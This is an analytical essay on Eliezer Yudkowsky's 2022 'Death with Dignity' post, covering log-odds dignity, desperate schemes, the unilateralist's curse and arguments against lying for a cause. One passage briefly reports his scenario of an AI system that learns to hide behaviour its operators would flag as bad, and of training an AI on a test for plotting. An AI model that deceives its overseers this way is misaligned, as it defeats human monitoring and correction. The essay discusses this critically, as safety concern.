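# Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" warning against unethical and desperate schemes

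## What did the "Death with Dignity" post say, and how seriously was it meant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity. He also founded LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that became one of the main places where people argue about that danger. Much of the argument is about the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI system that reliably pursues what its makers intend, even if it is far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky has long held that a misaligned system that capable would kill everyone.

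On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. It opens by claiming that humanity will not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He wrote that MIRI had not solved it either, but at least knew that it hadn't. He thought the schemes of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had no chance of working. He wrote that Chris Olah's work on reading the internals of neural networks might, at best, let somebody at a leading lab warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. He predicted that managers would carry on because the warning was uncertain and rival projects were close behind. If one or two labs did hold back, he expected another to build the fatal system a year or so later.

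Yudkowsky advised readers who believed this to stop fixing their hopes on survival, which he considered out of reach, and to aim at helping humanity "die with dignity". Most of the post is a question-and-answer section, which begins by rejecting resignation. In Q1 an imagined questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, and Yudkowsky replies that giving up would not improve Earth's odds. He does admit that he was trying a little less hard himself. He had worked hardest when he put the chance of survival nearer 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off.

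### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky, half in jest, defines "dignity" in the post as humanity's log odds of survival, measured in bits. The odds are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log odds are the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity.

If the chance of survival is 0.001%, the odds are 1 to 99,999 and the log odds are about −16.61. A project that doubles the chance to 0.002% raises the odds to 1 to 49,999 and the log odds to about −15.61, which adds one bit of dignity. Rounded to whole percentages, the chance goes from 0% to 0%, which is how Yudkowsky describes it in the post.

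This rests on what Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve, an S-shaped graph of the chance of success against the quality of the effort. Near the bottom the curve is almost flat, so good work hardly changes the chance. On a log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, and equal amounts of good work count equally whatever humanity's current chance. About seventeen one-bit projects, each doubling the odds, would raise the chance from 0.001% to 50%. Yudkowsky grants that with enough bits nobody would die, but he tells his readers not to count on it.

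Christiano disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked its use of log odds as a unit because people with very different values of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, can agree on it. He imagined a research success so large that it cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%. The same success might move Yudkowsky from 99% to 98%. In percentages, they seem to disagree about how much the work achieved, since one sees the risk halved and the other sees it fall by about a hundredth. In log odds, the two changes are similar, at 1.17 and 1.01 bits.

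Another commenter compared the situation to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives everybody about 3.32 bits. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials believes that 6.64 bits remain, and someone who thinks it has ten believes that about 30 remain. They can still agree on how much progress they have made, but that doesn't settle whether they will open the lock, the question on which Yudkowsky and his critics disagreed most.

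### Why change the goal at all?

In *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, Cleo Nardo reconstructs the post's reasoning as a response to a psychological problem: people who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, even though some action would still give them their best chance. They lie in bed depressed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures.

Nardo sees three ways out of this. You can change your psychology so that tiny chances move you to act, which would be ideal, but the historical record suggests it is really hard. You can change your beliefs by persuading yourself that something you do will make survival likely. Or you can do what Yudkowsky proposes and change your goal from humanity surviving the century to your own actions raising the log odds that it does. Survival is all or nothing, but log odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity,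 so you can nearly always make some progress.

Changing either a belief or a goal is risky, because the best policy after the change may differ from the best policy before it. Nardo argues for changing the goal rather than the belief, because beliefs are connected by inference. A person who makes themselves believe one comforting falsehood will infer others from it, and will end up predicting AI developments badly and making silly decisions. A substitute goal close to the original should do less damage.

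Readers disagreed about whether the new goal was motivating. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right aim was to maximise the log odds of survival, but still found the framing "demotivating and depressing". A commenter called AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for "dignity" than for a future worth having. Another reader reported that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, suggested that people try both attitudes and keep whichever works for them. This handful of personal reports doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

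### The objection from expected log odds

Nardo's argument depends on the substitute goal staying close to the original, but a LessWrong commenter showed that the two can diverge when someone tries to maximise expected log odds, which are the average log odds over the possible outcomes of a gamble.

Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether humanity has a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a sure 0.5%. But if each outcome of the flip is scored separately in log odds, the scores are −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, while the sure 0.5% scores −7.64. The gamble now scores worse by about two thirds of a bit. Under this scoring, a sure 0.32% would be as good as the gamble, even though the gamble really gives humanity a 0.55% chance.

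So the ranking of the same two options depends on when the uncertainty resolves, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for coherent choice under risk. The commenter concluded that someone who maximised expected log odds would sometimes avoid learning facts that bear on survival. In the coin flip example, a person who starts at 0.55% and learns whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1% can expect to lose about 0.8 bits of "dignity" just by finding out.

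Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a short-term guide, and compared using them to a gambler's habit of staking only a fraction of the bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets should refuse one with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy, even though its expected value is positive. The habit makes sense only if there will be later chances to gain log odds, there is no prospect of gaining a large amount of probability all at once, and the horizon reaches the point where gains begin to matter less. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," he wrote, and you pursue dignity in the meantime, while humanity is still at the bottom of the curve.

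The commenter was not fully satisfied. Someone who expects to keep gaining log odds should immediately raise their estimate of survival, since a coherent reasoner cannot predict which way their own estimate will move. Another LessWrong user, Vaniver, argued more simply that a unit of measurement is not a measure of value. People count their wealth in dollars, for example, without caring equally about every dollar.

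If the post were decision theory, I would conclude that the objection is correct and that the reply concedes the part that matters.

The real goal is the absolute probability of survival, and log odds are a way of keeping score. The rest of the post warns against desperate schemes. If dignity were the final goal, part of the case against them would follow from measuring it in log odds, because expected log odds automatically penalise gambles. Since the final goal is survival, Yudkowsky has to show that such schemes lower the chance of it.

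### How much of it was a joke?

The post's April Fools' Day date made it easy to dismiss as a joke. In the last exchange, Q6, the questioner hopes that it was one. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!", and then calls the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really became that desperate. When the questioner presses him on which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true and let nothing else decide. Some readers later objected that the Q6 answer was a lie. Others could not tell whether Yudkowsky was speaking as himself or playing a character for the day.

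Bensinger largely clarified how seriously the post was meant in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, endorsed before he posted it. He said that, as far as he knew, only the title and the answer to Q6 were jokes. The title was funny because neither a high p(doom) nor a way to stay motivated is a strategy. Figures such as "0%" were loose talk, which he said appears in all of Yudkowsky's posts. In the rest of the post, he wrote, Yudkowsky honestly stated his own views and sincerely suggested that people who shared his pessimism adopt the same attitude to guard against self-deception.

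Bensinger also separated Yudkowsky's opinion from MIRI's policy. He said that MIRI did not require its staff to think in terms of death with dignity and had not given up on reducing the risk. He confirmed that a plurality of its research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought the chance of success very low and would run the organisation accordingly. He added that this was not a big change, since the *Financial Times* had reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares's estimate had risen to double figures for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperation between key people impressed him, and had then come back down.

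It was also false that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. Bensinger cited a survey he had run a year earlier, in which he asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Five MIRI researchers answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Two of them were about as gloomy as Yudkowsky's post, and three left roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding that outcome. Bensinger warned that so small a sample might not represent the team, and the question also covers losses short of extinction, but those three answers are enough to refute the claim about "everyone".

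Yudkowsky also denied that MIRI had committed itself to pessimism whatever the evidence, and its later conduct supports him. After the release of ChatGPT widened public discussion of extinction risk, MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act, and in 2023 it shifted its strategy to policy. MIRI (2024) then stated its objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which an organisation resigned to extinction would have had little reason to attempt.

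Yudkowsky's earlier use of the phrase is further evidence that he meant it. He had been using it for months in the "late 2021 MIRI conversations", a series of written discussions with other researchers that MIRI published from November 2021. The unsigned *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects examples from six of them. In the earliest, published on 11 November, Yudkowsky said that he saw no way out through hard work alone. People could only prepare for a "miracle", meaning a surprise showing that his model was wrong in a way that made survival easier. Preparing for an unknown miracle, he said, probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline" (the course of events he thought most likely), because a civilisation that was failing competently would be better placed to use a lucky break.

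In the other conversations, dignity mostly describes how competently people fail. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that has begun to avoid behaviour its operators would detect as bad. In the scenario he thinks most likely, the operators congratulate themselves on how good it has become. With what he calls unrealistic amounts of dignity, they recognise the danger and back off, but they still cannot align the system and somebody else goes ahead. He considers it undignified to train an AI directly on the test meant to reveal whether it is plotting, more undignified to see it fail the test and proceed anyway, and worse still never to have thought of having a test. The April post turned this scale into a goal a person could work towards and gave it a unit of measurement.

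### The six questions

Each number in the question-and-answer section refers to an imagined questioner, who may ask follow-up questions, so "Q4" covers several exchanges.

- Q1: Does dying with dignity mean accepting death and ceasing to fight?
- Q2: Should someone with a clever plan act as if it will work, on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise?
- Q3: Should people run through the streets wailing about doom, and what harm would it do if they did?
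- Q4: Should people lie to keep others calm or to gain resources, or break other ethical rules, if it might save the world?
- Q5: How safe is Yudkowsky to be around as the world ends, how safe are his fans, and is it wise to speak plainly when some listeners may turn desperate?
- Q6: Is all of this an April Fools' joke?

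## Why would a desperate scheme make survival less likely?

The questioner in Q2 wants to act as if a clever scheme will save the world, despite strong arguments that it can't, because everybody dies anyway if those arguments are right. Yudkowsky refuses at once, calling this an escape route from unpleasant thoughts. He says anyone who takes it has left reality for an imaginary world that is easier to save. The questioner then asks what is wrong with the proposal in terms of expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

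The expected-utility case for a desperate scheme is quite strong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the scheme is workable. If it is, trying it saves everyone, and if it isn't, humanity dies whether or not anyone tries it, so trying loses nothing. The same reasoning holds if the chance is one in a million. A person doesn't have to be deluded to reason like this. They can expect the scheme to fail and still plan entirely for the world in which it succeeds, since that is the only world where their plans make any difference.

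The reasoning is valid, so any mistake must be in the premise that everybody dies unless the scheme works. Let q be the chance that the scheme saves the world, s the chance that humanity survives some other way if nobody tries it, and c the share of s that trying it would destroy. When q is small, trying helps only if q is greater than about c × s. The questioner has set s to zero, so any q above zero is enough. Yudkowsky doesn't write the problem out like this, but each of his answers amounts to saying that the questioner has misjudged q, s or c.

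Trying the scheme is also different from acting as if it will work. Somebody who tries it while remembering that q is one in a thousand will still balk at a large sacrifice, but will sacrifice almost anything if they start acting as if q were 1.

### Yudkowsky's answers

His most basic answer is that a desperate scheme relies on one particular surprise, picked because the scheme needs it. If humanity survives, he expects it to be thanks to a miracle, by which he means a helpful surprise, and to people with the resources and clear heads to use it. Something somewhere is more likely to turn out easier than expected than the one thing the scheme needs, and a person who has arranged all their work around one lucky break is badly placed to notice a different one.

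Yudkowsky thinks helpful surprises are uncommon. When engineers are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, he says, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. So s is small, but he thinks most of the remaining hope is in helpful surprises. Nobody has a record of surviving worlds to check this against. Christiano agreed with this part of the post. He wrote that people who reason "well, if there's a chance, it has to be X" are very often doomed from the start, and that it is often better to prepare for good surprises in a vaguer way.

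A real case soon appeared in the comments on the post. A computer science student at MIT wrote that the post had persuaded two in a group of three friends not to work on alignment. The student reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, trying was hopeless, so their only hope was that he was wrong and the field was somewhat ridiculous or easily solved. Christiano called this a particularly extreme instance of the behaviour the post criticises. Bensinger added that a low chance of success is not negligible.

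Yudkowsky's next answer is that people don't stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it's true, and assume that it's false too. For example, a plan might work only if advanced AI arrives late, the leading lab listens to warnings, its rivals follow, a known safety technique carries over to much stronger systems, and the first failure is mild enough to allow a second try. If each of these has an independent 20% chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. The planner is then planning for a world with about one chance in three thousand of being real, even though each assumption had a one-in-five chance of being true.

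The example is too harsh because it assumes independence, when one lab listening probably makes its rivals more likely to listen too. Yudkowsky's version is also a little too strict. He says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, you would get to make exactly one such assumption, ever. But the joint probability matters, not the number of assumptions, so two at 50% each are safer than one at 10%. His practical complaint still holds, because he says that people who reason this way usually aren't keeping track at all.

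He then turns to q itself. He says a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working in a complicated, untested domain has a 0% chance in real life. Even a scheme that Yudkowsky himself thought was certain to work in theory might have about a 50% chance after accounting for unexpected disasters. He expects alignment to be this difficult, like rocket prototyping and computer security "but worse", because nobody has done anything like it before, the target is small, some of the forces involved push against you, and you can't fully test the system before you face those forces.

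Yudkowsky has no data to support converting 40% to 0%, and Bensinger has said that zeros like this one are loose talk. Lowering the estimate is easier to defend than lowering it all the way to zero. A planner's first estimate covers only the obstacles they have thought of, and in a domain nobody has worked in before, many obstacles will be unforeseen.

Yudkowsky says that such schemes are usually harmful. They take people and money away from work that doesn't depend on a lucky guess and that would prepare humanity to use an unexpected opportunity. They also tend to come from poor planners. Someone who answers every objection with "if not, we're all doomed anyway" has given up the normal way of catching a bad plan. That answer can defend any scheme, even two that would wreck each other, so it can't help anyone choose between them. People can also use it to dismiss the objection that a scheme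 would do damage as easily as the objection that it would fail.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone is careful and well-meaning, someone may still carry out a harmful scheme. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which each of several people can take an action alone, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts on their own estimate of the action's value. If the action is harmful, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough for it to happen. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

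In their model, an action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. Suppose V is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person wrongly approves the action if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If N people's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them approves is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, or about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. If the ten voted instead, the chance of a majority wrongly approving would be about 0.2%.

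Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. Desperation would presumably add a bias, because a person who thinks there is nothing left to lose stops subtracting a scheme's harms from its benefits. If that raised everyone's estimate by half a standard deviation, each person would wrongly approve 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten did so would rise to 97.5%. But people who read the same websites probably make similar mistakes, which would lower the chance that at least one of them wrongly approves.

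Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their reasoning, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or correct their estimate of the action's value by assuming that everybody else has considered it and declined. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid below their valuation, because winning suggests that they have overvalued the item. The correction can be large. If true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in people's estimates have the same spread, each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

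This is their model, and Yudkowsky never invokes it in the Q&A. But people in his circle knew of it. In November 2021, Bensinger added a note to one of the MIRI conversations telling readers who didn't know about the unilateralist's curse to read an explanation of it.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical doubt about their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, treats this passage as a concession that the historical record does not support the case against unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer their own doubt by saying that successful mavericks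 may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good by offsetting that deference.

For desperate schemes, the historical dispute matters less than a limit in the model. The curse explains why people will try harmful schemes too often, but it can't show that any particular scheme is harmful, because the model takes a negative V as an input. Support for a negative V has to come from somewhere else, such as Yudkowsky's claims about q and c.

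### The Hail Mary thread

In American football, a Hail Mary is a long, hopeful throw by a team that has run out of time for anything better. One reader of the post asked about Hail Mary strategies that people had discarded as too risky, on the principle that "A cornered rat should always fight." Yudkowsky asked whether these strategies did much damage when they failed. He said he was much more cheerful about the ones that don't explode and take out the timelines that still had hope.

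The reader admitted that most of them had such downsides, but had some hope that mass propaganda could get people to coordinate. They wanted AI developers to form a cartel to stop racing each other, and wanted the world to shun researchers who advance AI capabilities, halt the semiconductor supply chain indefinitely, and set computer hardware back by a few years. The aim was to gain time in which a miracle might happen. Yudkowsky asked how likely these plans were to work, and how likely the world was to survive if they did gain another three or six years. The reader replied that they weren't well calibrated on chances below 1%, but agreed that the odds were low. They then suggested pairing researchers so that one controlled an electrode in the other's pleasure centre, and giving them free access to methamphetamine and LSD.

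Yudkowsky then asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and have almost everybody die anyway, even if it worked. He advised people to "exhale, step back" and avoid damaging the reputations of those who were gathering resources and watching for the first signs of a miracle. He wrote that people who imagine they must be gaining something by throwing away their ethics only harm the surviving worlds.

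Yudkowsky did not oppose long shots as such. When the same reader asked about enhancing human intelligence, he said he didn't think there was time but would favour starting anyway. Another commenter proposed running for office in one or two small districts as a test, which would take four months at most. A failed campaign would waste that time for one person but leave everyone else's work about where it was. In the inequality, c is then close to zero, and a tiny q can be enough.

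The sharpest objection in the thread was that the post assumed no rule-breaking strategy would work. The reader who raised it said people should adopt such strategies if they offered, say, "+1e-5 odds of success", or one chance in a hundred thousand. Another commenter, describing Yudkowsky's view, replied that most people's judgements about gains of this size are wrong, and systematically wrong even about whether a strategy helps or hurts.

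A desperate scheme can reduce the chance of survival more than it adds to it. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and a scheme adds 0.001 percentage points but removes one hundredth of the existing chance, or 0.01 percentage points, by discrediting the people working on the problem. The loss is ten times the gain, so the chance of survival falls from 1% to 0.991%. To break even, the scheme could remove no more than one thousandth of the existing chance, and nobody can estimate damage to a movement's reputation that precisely.

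But the same imprecision also weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because without a measurement accurate to within a thousandth, nobody can be sure that the hidden harm exceeds a thousandth. To reach his conclusion for every such scheme, he would have to show that each one does at least that much hidden harm, and neither he nor the commenter shows this. One participant in the thread suspected that people who bring up secondary effects are sometimes looking for reasons not to break popular rules, and pointed out how easy it is to stop looking for further effects once you have the answer you wanted.

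Yudkowsky's pessimism also makes this part of his case harder to defend, because the smaller humanity's existing chance of survival is, the less a scheme can destroy. If that chance is 0.1%, a scheme that adds one in a hundred thousand (0.001%) breaks even when it destroys one hundredth of the existing chance. If the chance is only 0.001%, the scheme could destroy all of it and still break even. So a reader who takes Yudkowsky's gloomiest figures literally can't rely much on the damage to other people's efforts. For that reader, the warning depends on q, that is, on whether the promised gain is real, and the evidence on that is mostly Yudkowsky's judgement about plans in untested domains.

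### Playing to your outs

Ladish proposed "play to your outs" as a replacement for "death with dignity". He got the phrase from Eli Rose, who knew it from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. It's better for a player who is far behind to work out which cards could still win the game, and to play as though one of them will come up, even if that is unlikely. Trying to limit the damage is tempting, but it nearly always ends in defeat.

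Ladish's strategy sounds a lot like what Q2 rejects, since the card player assumes something improbable because they lose otherwise, and plans around it. Ladish says he is not telling people to condition on some unlikely clever scheme, but admits that the framing carries that risk. He considers his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's. People who have no outs should look for some, such as alignment methods that might work, very talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race between developers. They shouldn't take the nearest thing to an out and try to make it work.

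He also distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely to. This differs from Q2, as the inequality makes clear. If something is necessary on every route to survival, humanity dies without it, so s is zero and the questioner's argument holds. The schemer in Q2 has a plan that might be sufficient but talks about it as if it were necessary.

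Joe Collman, commenting on the post, objected that people in the real world, unlike *Magic* players, don't know all their outs. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of will feel that they are doing the right thing, but may be wrecking outs they never noticed. Another commenter added that one of your outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than you expect, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a miracle. In that case, ordinary good play beats almost any gamble. A third expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes much of the time.

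Ladish guards against rash acts mainly by denying that the slogan "playing to your outs" permits bad plans, and he agrees with Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that violent or crazy schemes are mostly stupid and would probably fail. One commenter objected that most violent plans may well be bad, but someone playing to their outs wants to know whether the *best* remaining plan is violent, and under the slogan they should follow that plan even if it improves the odds by only 0.02%.

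In his replies, Ladish was a little frustrated at having to add the warning, and compared it to telling people to stand up to bullies but remember not to murder anyone. He thought that having too few good plans was a bigger problem than having too many dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. A commenter largely agreed, but pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. A slogan that helps most of its readers can therefore still do net harm if it pushes a few of them toward harmful plans. Ladish accepted that this was a legitimate concern, but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, although its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo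 subway still killed more than a dozen people.

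## Why not lie or break ethical rules if everyone will die anyway?

In Q3, Yudkowsky advises against running through the streets wailing about doom. He says this would make people associate belief in the danger with those who can't control their emotions, and would leave humanity in a worse position if an unexpected hope appeared. The questioner in Q4 then asks whether to lie instead and pretend that everything is fine, so that people at least die with a smile. Yudkowsky replies that this isn't dignified either, and that if everyone is going to die anyway, he may as well speak plainly first.

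The questioner then argues that calm, oblivious people won't interfere if a real chance turns up, and that a group that lies to its supporters about how much hope there is will have more resources to spend on that chance. Yudkowsky tells the questioner never to reason with expected utilities again and explains why with an example about robbing a bank.

### The bank robbery

Suppose somebody suggests robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor. Some people immediately think of the cost of insuring banks, the chance of getting caught, the damage to their reputation, and what would happen if everybody with a good cause did the same. They see these as consequences in the same sense as the money the poor receive. Yudkowsky considers such people well suited to consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their consequences.

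Other people count only the help to the poor as a consequence. If you ask them casually whether the robbery is a good idea, they may well say, "What if everyone did that?" But if you ask them about consequences, they think they are allowed to mention only direct and obvious ones. They take consequentialism to mean that they have to do anything shown to have a good consequence. When somebody points out the damage robberies do, they treat it as an objection to consequentialism, when it is a consequence they left out. Yudkowsky advises them to give up this kind of reasoning and ask themselves informally what is good or bad behaviour.

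If they persist, Yudkowsky says, they will end up like Hollywood villains, who describe a grand scheme that breaks many ethical rules for some enormous benefit while the audience knows it won't work. You can safely be a consequentialist only if you recognise when you are giving that speech yourself.

The comparison proves little by itself, since a film villain's plan fails because a screenwriter wanted it to, and film heroes often win with wild schemes. AI_WAIFU objected to Yudkowsky appealing to genre, because the hero of his own Harry Potter novel has the opposite attitude to the post's. But the comparison does suggest a useful check: imagining someone else making your argument and asking whether you would believe them.

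The questioner protests that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, already know not to rob banks. Yudkowsky answers that people who understand why robbery is harmful will recognize the same reasons in a new problem with different details. He thinks the questioner failed to do this when proposing to lie to get resources.

One commenter questioned the example of robbing banks. They could not see how consequentialism leads to the general conclusion that it is wrong, and asked Yudkowsky to explain his reasoning. The post lists several kinds of harm but doesn't estimate any of them.

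An ordinary robbery may do more harm than good even without counting the subtle harms. Suppose the robber would otherwise give $10,000 a year from their wages, and has a 50% chance of spending five years in prison. The expected loss to charity is $25,000, so stealing less than that leaves the poor worse off, before counting the harm to frightened bank staff. But if someone could steal millions with little risk of detection, the case against it would rest mostly on lost trust and imitation, and Yudkowsky doesn't indicate how large those harms are. The example therefore shows what to count, without showing that the harms always outweigh the benefits.

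### What a lie costs

The questioner asks again what the downside of lying is. Yudkowsky answers that if good people were liars, their words would carry no information, and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. Anyone in a position to use a miracle would need others to act on their word. If they had spent years telling everyone that things were fine, they would first have to undo that deception, and Yudkowsky asks why anybody would believe them.

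Pablo Repetto, a commenter, objected that this misrepresents information theory. If someone mostly tells the truth, and listeners know it, their words still convey information. This is correct, but even occasional false announcements can make rare news much less believable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a real opportunity has appeared, and a researcher always announces one when it has. If the researcher never makes a false announcement, listeners can be sure that an announcement is true. If the researcher also announces an opportunity in one tenth of the cases where there is none, the chance that an announcement is true falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. The announcement still makes an opportunity about nine times as likely, so it isn't meaningless, but most listeners would want better odds before setting aside their other work to help.

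Honesty about other subjects doesn't necessarily repair this. Another commenter, Alex Vermillion, compared it to asking prisoners on death row whether they are innocent. If people know that you will lie when the stakes are high enough, they can't trust you in those situations, and somebody trying to save the world is always in one.

Repetto also pointed out that people often don't notice lies. A liar won't necessarily lose anyone's trust, and a man who lies to his child about the death of the family dog should not lose his business partners over it. This is a good reply to a blanket claim that lying destroys trust, but it helps the questioner less than it seems to. Someone who has kept people calm by telling them things are fine must admit the lie to get them to act, just when he most needs to be believed. Yudkowsky's answer is weaker against a lie to someone whose trust nobody will need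 again.

### The price argument

When the questioner starts to suggest something cleverer, Yudkowsky cuts them off. He says there might be an argument about whether to violate your ethics if the world were actually going to be saved, but he sees no reason to do it for a plan that won't save the world. "Even if you have a price, should you be that cheap?" he asks. He says his own ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure".

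Yudkowsky concedes that saving the world might perhaps justify breaking a rule, but he predicts that no unethical act available to anyone would really save it. His argument depends mostly on this empirical prediction, because a reader who accepts the concession and believes they have found a plan that would work has a reason to go ahead. Yudkowsky supports the prediction with his general pessimism about clever schemes, and doesn't go through particular acts to show that each would fail.

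Knowing that a lie will almost certainly fail to save the world isn't enough to dissuade someone who reasons by expected utility. Suppose they think that telling a serious lie is as bad as one death, and that saving the world means saving eight billion lives. They should then tell the lie if it raises the chance of success by more than one in eight billion. A plan that is almost certain to fail can still easily exceed that threshold. To dissuade this person, Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim, which he does believe, that lying doesn't raise the chance of survival at all, or lowers it.

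The price argument also fits awkwardly with how the post measures dignity. A dishonest project that doubled humanity's chance of survival would earn one bit of dignity, the same as an honest one. The reader who was willing to break rules for one chance in a hundred thousand was applying the post's arithmetic literally.

Someone can consistently hold the position as Yudkowsky phrases it by believing in rules that give way only when breaking them is nearly certain to prevent a catastrophe, so that tiny chances of preventing one never justify breaking them. Many people probably think like this. But this is deontology, or ethics based on rules, and the questioner had asked for a reason in terms of expected utility. The participant in the Hail Mary thread who was suspicious of talk about secondary effects suspected that it could hide this kind of thinking. They granted that the familiar rules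 are useful and time-tested, but said that appeals to unforeseen consequences can be "convenient cover" for utilitarians who have become deontologists without saying so.

### The 2008 essays

Yudkowsky had openly made a version of this switch in October 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that evolution shaped people to seize power in the sincere belief that the tribe would be better off with them in charge, and then to use that power for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware" and proposes a rule that sounds like nonsense: people who want what is best for the tribe should never seize power by cheating, even when the tribe would gain from it.

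Yudkowsky defends ethical rules by their consequences. He argues that when people start to think the end justifies the means, the results are awful, so somebody who cares about results shouldn't think that way. He calls this "reflective consequentialism". He applies the rules to himself, and says he doesn't steal from banks to fund altruistic projects because he is human. He doesn't claim that the rules are right in themselves, or that a well-designed AI without the human weakness for power would need them.

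*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* found new readers after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after the "dignity" post. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major funder of effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Several posts about the collapse on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, linked to the essay, including one that called fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable. His fraud resembles robbing a bank for charity, but these links don't show that he reasoned like the questioner in Q4.

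Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Ethical Injunctions*, posted on 20 October 2008. An ethical injunction is a rule you keep even when breaking it looks right, because it's more likely that you have made a mistake. One reason to have such rules is corrupted hardware, and another is that some acts are "black swan bets", which occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons that weren't in the person's model. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that robbing a bank could sometimes be for the best. He compares it to buying a lottery ticket, which you can't justify by pointing out that some tickets win, because you can't know in advance which ones will.

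Yudkowsky argues that adding both risks to the calculation and redoing it may not fix the problem, because the reasoning you use to correct for corruption may itself be corrupt. He also observes that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always seem to want looser rules. Some were already urging him to lie about the Singularity, the expected arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, to win more support. He thought they had no idea of the risks, such as having to protect each lie from every truth that might expose it.

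But Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could endorse absolute rules. His best example of a justified exception is the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a civilian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic programme during the Second World War, killing eighteen people. One of them, Knut Haukelid, considered warning a watchman who had helped them, but decided that it might endanger the mission. Yudkowsky couldn't say a word against what they did, even though he thought Germany very likely wouldn't have built the bomb anyway.

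In a follow-up the next day, Yudkowsky took a stricter position. He approved of the absolute rule that stops a Catholic priest from reporting what a serial killer says in confession, because without it the killer would never have come, and the priest would have had no chance to talk him out of killing again. By the same reasoning, if others can guess that you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they can't trust your word at that moment. Yudkowsky concluded that unless he had some ethics he would keep even with the world at stake, he had no ethics at all. One reader objected that being known to put humanity's welfare ahead of your own integrity could also have significant advantages.

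Yudkowsky's 2022 argument against selling one's ethics for a failure is weaker than his 2008 position, because it restrains people only while they are pessimistic about their schemes, and not once they become convinced that a particular lie would save the world. The 2022 position also makes an exception for some people. In 2008, he said that everybody ran on corrupted hardware, and he mocked readers who thought that knowing this made them safe to calculate consequences. In 2022, he allows people who naturally notice hidden consequences to go on calculating, which does nothing to protect someone who wrongly believes they are one of them.

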